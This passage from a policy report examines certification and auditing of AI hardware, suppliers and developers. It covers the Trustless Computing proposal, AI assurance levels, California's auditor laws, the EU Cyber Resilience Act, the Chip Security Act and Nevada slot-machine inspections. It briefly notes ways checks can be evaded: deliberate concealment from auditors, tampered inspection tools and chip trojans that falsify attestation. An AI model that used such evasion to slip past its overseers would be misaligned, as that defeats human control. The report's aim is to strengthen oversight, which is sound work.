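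Sending findings to more people creates a different risk, because unrepaired flaws are valuable to attackers. Since 2021 China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for spying. An international certification body would have to choose carefully where to put its laboratories and limit who can read their unpublished reports. It could publish the number and severity of findings at once, then the details after vendors have had time to repair the flaws.

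### Who can remove the inspectors

Gujarat's regulator could already cancel an auditor's certificate before the experiment, but without reliable repeat readings it had little evidence to act on. A certification body needs that kind of evidence, and it must be able to operate without any laboratory it removes. If only three laboratories can inspect accelerators, removing one could delay every new product. The body could limit a suspension to the kind of work the laboratory did badly, and it should pay to train new laboratories before it needs them.

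Somebody must also be able to discipline the certification body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and can fine them or bar them from the work. The proposed AI version would be a non-profit body, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

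Within one country, the government might be able to oversee the certification body, but rival states have no shared government to do this. If one state can dismiss the head of the body, the others have little reason to trust its certificates. If dismissal requires every state to agree, a state that the head favours can block it. A long fixed term with removal by a large majority is probably the best compromise, though it still depends on members being willing to vote against a powerful state.

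### The Trustless Computing Certification Body

The Trustless Computing Certification Body is a proposal meant to answer all these questions together. It grew out of a 2015 application for European research funding, and its promoters launched it publicly in 2021. They want it to become an intergovernmental organisation that certifies secure communication devices and control systems for advanced AI.

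*Trustless Computing Paradigms* requires the designs of all critical hardware to be public, down to the chip's description files and the firmware, without confidentiality agreements. Providers must also make a copy of their server rooms available for anyone to test. Investigators would check the backgrounds of staff, managers and shareholders who could influence security, but the rules would still treat them as untrusted by default. Randomly chosen citizens would watch sensitive steps, including chip production and any entry to a server room. Devices would be assembled behind glass walls on busy city streets.

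The rule on public designs would exclude today's leading accelerators, though a small open root of trust might meet it.

The reviewers would have strong incentives to report flaws only to the certification body. These incentives would stop them from selling their discoveries, but would also give one organisation a private list of unrepaired flaws. If the body ignored a warning, as NIST did with Dual_EC_DRBG, reviewers would need to be allowed to publish it.

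The promoters' page *Trustless Computing Certification Body*, updated in October 2024, still describes the organisation as a proposal. It reports a proof-of-concept device and interest from nine states and three intergovernmental organisations. Founding partners would pay an average of 2 million Swiss francs each. The page names no certified product, so the body had apparently not certified any by then.

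Under its unusual neutrality rule, the organisation would suspend applications from the United States, China and Israel until all three had applied. This would stop any of them from shaping the scheme before the others had applied. It would also let any one of them keep the other two out by not applying, which could leave an AI certification body without the United States, which designs most of the chips.

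### The scheme for lawful access

The most controversial requirement is that providers must give courts a way to obtain users' data. Guerreschi and Dhawan (2018), in *Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body*, argue that existing security certifications fail overwhelmingly because powerful states want to keep their ability to hack suspects. Controlled access for courts would reduce that motive. They accept that this access adds risk, but claim that users would still be safer than with any available alternative.

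The provider would divide keys and data among guarded rooms in at least three countries, not all in the same military or intelligence alliance. Nobody could enter a room without at least five randomly chosen local citizens present. When local authorities made a request, the citizens and a legal expert would check that the court order was valid. A board of 15 legal and security experts would decide on foreign requests. If someone tried to abuse the system, a qualified majority of the citizens could destroy everything in the room.

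*Trustless Computing Paradigms* says that an attacker would need to succeed in all three countries to obtain the keys, and also that the data would survive the destruction of one room. These claims are not quite consistent, because if the data can be recovered from the remaining two rooms, an attacker would need to succeed in only two countries.

Many security experts reject such schemes altogether. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen of them, including Anderson, argued that giving governments access makes systems more complicated, creates a concentrated target for attackers and leaves no good way to decide which governments qualify. The 15-member board at least answers the last objection. The other two remain, because the rooms would be critical components under the scheme's own terms.

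The argument for lawful access assumes that states would stop weakening other products once they had it, which seems doubtful. Lawful access might satisfy a court investigating a crime, but an intelligence agency usually wants access that neither its target nor a panel of foreign judges knows about. A certification body for accelerators does not need to settle this dispute, because it could copy the public designs and the witnesses without the access scheme.

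### Can citizens judge the process?

*Trustless Computing Paradigms* claims that security depends entirely on how well people organise the work, and that moderately informed citizens can judge the organisation even if they cannot judge the technology. It compares certification to elections, where someone who knows nothing about statistics can watch officials empty a ballot box, count the papers and write down the total.

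Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and that the voting computers used in 2005 had not allowed this. The ruling supports the ideal behind the claim, but it also suggests that watching people operate a computer is a poor substitute for watching them count paper ballots.

As a rough test, the table covers past failures and whether an informed citizen with access to the procedures could have noticed the problem in time.

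| Failure | Could a citizen have noticed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Probably, once experts had objected | Nobody had explained the constants or properly answered the objection |
| Gujarat's old audits | Yes | Audits cost less than the measurements they required |
| 737 MAX | Partly | Boeing's employees were approving Boeing's work, but the crucial test result stayed inside the company |
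| ROCA and EUCLEAK, flaws in certified chips | Probably not | Experienced laboratories appeared to follow the rules |

Citizens seem able to recognise conflicts of interest, missing explanations and implausible prices, which experts inside a system may have learned to accept. But a process can look excellent and still miss a flaw, as happened with the chip failures, so citizens' approval is much weaker evidence than their objections. Citizens also rely on someone to describe the process to them, and in the survey about reviewing apps, people's preferences shifted when they read a longer explanation.

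A certification body could test whether citizen panels notice breaches of procedure by showing several panels the records of an inspection, some with a planted breach, and counting how many panels notice it. Until somebody does this, citizen witnesses are a sensible addition to expert inspection but shouldn't replace any of it.

### Oversight of AI developers

Oversight of the companies that develop AI is moving faster than certification of their suppliers, and it involves the same choices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of these companies. Several members of the group work for organisations that evaluate, test or insure AI, so they may gain from such audits, though they also know what audits involve. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

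| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | About $1 million or more | Problems in anything they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampered hardware, and collusion between several parties |
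| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest, and the rule that someone other than the audited company must pay them starts only at AAL-3. Given the results from Gujarat, it would be better to require independent payment from AAL-1.

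The audits would cover a developer's computing hardware, including how secure it is and what the company uses it for. But auditors would not look for tampering inside the chips until AAL-4, when they would take hardware samples apart. This looks expensive for the estimated budget. Inspectors would need to examine 299 chips to be fairly sure of catching tampering that affects 1% of a shipment. If each accelerator costs $30,000, those chips alone would cost about $9 million. Certified components would make the audits cheaper, because auditors could check that a developer was using the certified version instead of starting again at every data centre.

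California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets the state officially recognise "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit. However, an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, which may encourage some developers to get one.

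AB 1405 regulates the auditors more tightly. From 2029, when a company needs an audit of an AI system's controls to comply with state law, only a registered auditor may carry it out. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped this. Auditors must state what they could not examine and may not punish employees who report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

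Under both laws, the audited company still chooses its auditor. SB 813 allows the company to pay a market rate as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and AB 1405 also allows reasonable payment. A company can still pay a lenient auditor in full and hire the same one next year. Neither law provides for random repeat checks, so the state will depend heavily on complaints. Gizmodo's headline about the signing described the bills as "AI Industry-Approved".

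Neither law seems to reach hardware and software suppliers directly, because both concern AI systems and models rather than components such as accelerators and drivers. An auditor checking how a developer protects its model might ask about the chips, but could not make the chip maker hand over its firmware. Auditors in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could not do so either, unless the developer had negotiated that access in its purchase contract.

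## Enforcing the standard

Like an auditor, a standards body usually cannot force a chip maker to hand over its firmware. It can refuse a certificate, but that hurts only a vendor that needs one. RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, is a private organisation with no power to ground an aircraft. Developers follow its standard because the FAA, which has that power, accepts it as a way to show that software meets the law. A standards body for AI hardware would also have to get its standard accepted by a regulator that can enforce the law.

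### Where the power comes from

| Lever | Who acts | What triggers action | What the vendor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The buyer | A missing certificate, a failed acceptance test or a false claim | The order, and perhaps damages |
| Access to a market | A regulator in the buyer's country | A missing assessment, or a serious flaw the vendor does not fix | The right to sell there, and perhaps a fine |
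| Export licence | The government of the exporting country | A missing safeguard, or a chip that ends up with a forbidden user | Foreign sales |
| Insurance | The buyer's insurer | An application for cover, or a claim | Customers who would pay more to insure its products |
| Liability | An injured party and a court | Harm caused by a defect | Compensation |

Purchase contracts are the quickest way to enforce a standard because they need no new law. American federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data have to buy modules with a FIPS certificate. Certificates under the old version, FIPS 140-2, stopped counting for new purchases after 21 September 2026. Vendors without a current certificate effectively cannot make new federal sales, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*.

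Vendors that make false claims can lose money as well as sales. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly sold American public bodies video surveillance software with security flaws. That was about an hour and a half of Cisco's revenue, so contracts need larger penalties to deter a large vendor. Most buyers of accelerators have little power to demand such penalties, because they compete for chips from very few suppliers. But a handful of cloud companies could insist on inspection, especially if they all used the same contract clause.

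Insurers have enforced a standard before. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned down. The risk of model weight theft is much harder to price, since known cases are rare and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Insurance is therefore likely to work better against criminals than against the states that the SL5 draft is meant to defend against.

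Liability law has a similar gap. New European rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including firmware, as a product. A court can presume that a product that violates mandatory safety rules is defective. But only individuals can claim compensation, mainly for injury or damage to private property and data. An AI company whose weights leaked would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and vendors usually limit what they will pay.

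### The Cyber Resilience Act

The broadest law on market access is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*, it applies to all covered products placed on the EU market, wherever the maker is based.

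Since 11 September 2026, vendors have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. After that, a vendor that breaks them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can also order it to withdraw or recall the product.

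The Act sorts products into classes, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes in technical detail. Most products are in the default class, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products | The vendor |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, routers, processors with security-related functions | The vendor, if it fully follows a recognised European standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
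| Important, class II | Hypervisors, firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart cards, secure elements, devices that keep keys in a protected box | An outside body, with a European certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory |

Accelerators and their firmware are covered when a company sells them in the EU, but none of the classes names AI accelerators. TÜV Rheinland's *EU* explains that a product's core functionality determines its class. An accelerator's core function is arithmetic, so its maker could reasonably claim the default class and assess itself. A regulator might respond that confidential computing makes the chip a processor with security-related functions, which would put it in class I. The maker could still assess itself there if it followed a recognised standard.

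A root of trust that is a separate tamper-resistant chip would probably need an outside assessment. Under the Act, however, building such a component into a larger product does not by itself move that product into the higher class, so the same circuit could go without outside assessment once it is inside an accelerator. The Commission can add categories to the list, and data-centre accelerators would be a sensible addition. Even then, accelerators that a cloud company makes only for its own use would probably remain outside the Act, because nobody sells them.

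Outside assessment can also be fairly shallow. Assessors usually examine the vendor's technical documents and a sample of the product, which is much less thorough than a Common Criteria laboratory's examination of source code at EAL4.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising a different law, the Cybersecurity Act, to let the EU assess suppliers as well as products. The EU could designate countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, then bar high-risk suppliers linked to them from key parts of 18 critical sectors. It could bar a supplier because of who controls it, even if the supplier's products did well in an inspection. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove such suppliers' equipment. The 18 sectors include cloud computing and data centres, so the rules could cover accelerators if the Commission listed them as key components. The European Parliament and the member states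 must agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States already requires licences to export the most powerful AI chips to many countries. Smugglers get around this by buying chips legally in one country and moving them to another, often China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In early December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

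The bill became more flexible as it was revised. The original, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip and ordered a study of ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version its sponsor offered for the House defence bill in June, allows a year and accepts several methods, including regular on-site audits and signed statements from an American company that keeps control of the chips. Eastland's sources described the latest changes as minimal.

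Another permitted method is to time a reply from the chip. A server at a known place sends a random number, which the chip signs with its identity key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This works only if nobody has copied the key, so the root of trust is critical here too.

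*The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, which is not a ban. The text also doesn't require an independent inspection of the location mechanism, which would reassure foreign buyers. The Secretary would have to study whether later improvements might introduce new vulnerabilities, but no outside laboratory would have to read the code.

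Breaking the rules would count as an export-control violation, which can lead to fines, prison or the loss of the right to export, but catching violations is harder. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need ten more staff at the export-control office, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the office's limited resources have made it almost impossible to stop smuggling. A separate bill that has passed the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers would also help a certification body, since an engineer may know about a hidden change that no inspector would find.

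Opponents fear that such conditions will drive customers away. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

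The satellite example is a fair warning, because this lever works only while buyers lack good alternatives. It has become harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect some sites in person. NVIDIA has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

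### China and the H20

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claimed that American experts had said NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the alleged backdoor risks and provide evidence.

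NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a later statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", its chief security officer argued that a backdoor would be a gift to hackers and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and a proposal in the US Congress is not evidence about a chip already on sale. But NVIDIA's denial was only a vendor's word about its own product. Buyers would have learned far more from an independent inspection of the firmware and a sample of disassembled chips than from either statement. Customers install Fleet Intelligence knowingly, but it will probably still make the next such dispute worse because it shows that NVIDIA is willing to track its chips for the US government.

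China's power to demand answers from NVIDIA has shrunk because its regulators can no longer threaten the company with the loss of the Chinese data-centre market. NVIDIA's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was already near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

China may now be certifying AI chips itself. AI-Radar's *China Redefines Access to the AI Chip Market* reports a new national system in which T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, has a leading role. The article names no authority, rule or date, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Such a system would have a precedent in the lists of processors and operating systems it considers secure and reliable that a state evaluation centre began publishing in December 2023. Chinese government bodies use these lists when they buy computers, and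 all 18 processors on the first list came from Chinese companies. A similar list for accelerators might reflect who made them more than how carefully they were inspected.

### Could rival states accept one certificate?

Even friendly states accept only some of one another's certificates. About 30 countries belong to the agreement on recognising Common Criteria certificates. It generally covers only evaluations under a shared profile or up to EAL2, a level too low to require source code. China and Russia are not members.

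For anything deeper, each state would want its own experts to read the code. Microsoft, for example, has let governments, including China's and Russia's, examine Windows source code under controlled conditions since 2003. But a vendor that gives one state access can lose sales in another. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a Russian review of ArcSight, security software that the Pentagon also used. The following year, Congress required the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose such reviews.

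Chinese inspectors would have good reason to demand all the firmware's source code from NVIDIA, along with the tools to rebuild it, the chip's design and the right to take apart chips they had picked at random. American inspectors would have good reason to demand the same from Huawei. Each government would also worry that the other's inspectors might find a flaw and keep it secret to use for spying. Because the United States controls exports of the technology for designing advanced chips, NVIDIA would probably need a licence to show its designs to Chinese inspectors, and the US government has little reason to grant one.

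A more realistic arrangement is for states to inspect components together but certify them separately. Experts from each state could read the same code in a guarded room, rebuild it and agree on the hash of the finished program. Each state would then issue or refuse its own certificate for that hash. A small open-source root of trust is the obvious place to start, because nobody needs permission to read it. Export controls alone make a joint inspection of a whole accelerator unlikely in the near future.

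### Checks after the certificate

A vendor can prepare one excellent sample for the laboratory and sell something worse. The simplest defence is to buy the product anonymously and test it again. Energy Star, America's label for efficient appliances, adopted this practice after government investigators obtained the label for 15 fake products in 2010, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It then required outside certification and yearly retests of at least a tenth of the models in most categories.

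Security schemes recheck less. EUCC requires national authorities to sample at least 4% of certificates a year. If they chose at random at that minimum rate, a five-year certificate would have only about an 18% chance of a recheck (1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup>). Authorities choose by risk, which should raise the chance for products like accelerators. The body should also recheck whenever outsiders report a credible flaw, and it needs an address for reports that don't go through the vendor.

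A certification body also needs penalties short of withdrawal. It could set a deadline for a repair, then suspend the certificate for new sales, and withdraw it if the vendor does nothing or has lied. As a middle step, the FIPS programme moves expired certificates to a historical list. Agencies may not buy those modules for new systems, but they may keep using existing ones if they accept the risk. This would suit accelerators, because a data centre can't replace 50,000 chips in a week. A vendor that planted a backdoor should lose all its certificates at once, since nobody could trust the evidence behind the others.

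### Nevada's gambling machines

For decades, Nevada has inspected the source code of slot machines and checked machines in use. A rigged machine would cheat either the players or both the casino and the state, which taxes the casino's winnings.

1. The manufacturer applies for a state licence. Investigators examine its owners and finances, and the state can later take the licence away.
2. The manufacturer submits each new machine with its circuit diagrams, its programs and the source code of any program written specifically for gambling.
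3. The state's laboratory, or a private one registered with the state, tests whether the results are random and whether the machine will pay back at least 75% of the money staked over time.
4. The machine may have to complete a trial in a casino. The state then approves that version, and the manufacturer has to submit later changes for approval too.
5. State agents visit casinos without warning, open machines and compare a digital fingerprint of the program with the approved version on file.

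Casinos have to let the regulator's agents in as a condition of their own licences, so the regulator has power over both the vendor and the user. No scheme for accelerators has that power. A certification body could get a similar right of entry if every purchase contract included it, although a foreign government might block the visit.

An employee of the regulator caused Nevada's worst failure. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris, a programmer in the regulator's electronics laboratory, altered the equipment that agents used to check machines so that it installed his code in the machines they checked. Those machines would then pay a jackpot to anyone who inserted coins in a secret sequence. Police caught Harris in 1995, after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City.

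Inspectors of AI data centres should therefore treat their own checking tools as critical components. They could use two tools built by separate teams and compare the results. Another problem is that an accelerator reports on its own firmware through attestation, so a trojan in the chip could falsify the report. Nevada's agents largely avoid this problem because they can read a slot machine's program directly from its memory.

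### The queue for FIPS 140-3

Measures like these can do harm if the certification body is too slow. The FIPS programme publishes its queue, so outsiders can see delays build up. After a laboratory has tested a module, the programme checks the paperwork, waits for a free reviewer, reviews the report and sends comments to the laboratory. The module gets its certificate once the programme and the laboratory have settled every comment, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

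The programme began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in 2022 but had validated only 19 by early 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then offered provisional certificates to modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, said this had not shortened waiting times much. Lawlor counted 236 modules in the process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were working on them.

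The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the security engine of an Amazon server card waited 329 days for its review, which began in April 2026. sec-certs also recorded a 250-day wait for an Intel network component, whose review began in February. By 20 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 183 modules, 173 of them listed by name.

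| Where the 173 modules stood | Number |
|---|---|
| Under review | 74 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to answer or resubmit | 60 |
| Waiting for the programme to check the laboratory's answers | 22 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 13 |
| Final checks or payment | 4 |

Nine of the 13 modules without a reviewer had been waiting for less than four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, perhaps for reasons specific to them, such as an unpaid fee. Some of the longest delays are now in the exchange of comments. One Cisco router module had been waiting for its laboratory since January. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic's module had entered the process on 19 May. Six months later, the module was still at the comment stage.

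ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process, including preparation and laboratory tests, at 18 to 30 months, and the wait before review at nearly two years, which is far longer than in the recent cases. Even 18 months is too long for accelerators, whose makers now release a new generation about once a year, so inspection would have to start while engineers are still designing the chip. NIST is trying to automate part of the FIPS review, according to ThreatCluster's *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. Automation is better suited to running a fixed list of tests than to judging whether a design is sound.

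A government should not make a certificate compulsory until the certification body has enough reviewers. Otherwise the government will have to choose between halting sales and granting exceptions, and exceptions tend to go to the vendors that buyers depend on most.

### Small vendors and open-source projects

ABI Research estimates that a FIPS certificate can easily cost more than $200,000. That is trivial for NVIDIA but a serious expense for a new chip company with no sales. Strict certification could therefore protect the dominant vendors from competition. Open-source projects may have no income, and their volunteers could stop publishing code if doing so made them liable.

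Some open-source projects do get certified. The Legion of the Bouncy Castle, which maintains a free cryptography library, has three modules on NIST's list. Such projects usually need paying customers who want the certificate, and most of the packages that AI developers download have no such customers.

Open-source organisations raised this objection when the Commission first proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, and lawmakers changed the text. The final Act does not cover free software published outside any business. Foundations that support software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that sells open-source software in either of the important classes can do its own assessment if it publishes its technical documents. Small companies pay reduced assessment fees, and authorities cannot fine the smallest ones for missing the 24-hour deadline.

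These concessions are reasonable, but they leave a gap for AI, because a package that runs beside a model is critical whether or not its author was paid. The Act addresses this by requiring companies to check the outside components in the products they sell, which puts the duty on someone who earns money from the code. The duty does not cover an AI company that downloads a package for its own use, because the company is not selling a product that contains it. Its customers or insurers would have to require the inspection instead.

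Shared components can reduce inspection costs for small vendors. If a chip company uses an open root of trust that experts have already inspected, it pays only to have the connections to its own chip inspected. Large buyers could also pay into a common fund that covers part of small vendors' fees. Small vendors should not get a shallower inspection for a lower fee, since an attacker who wants the AI model will look for the weakest component, whoever made it.
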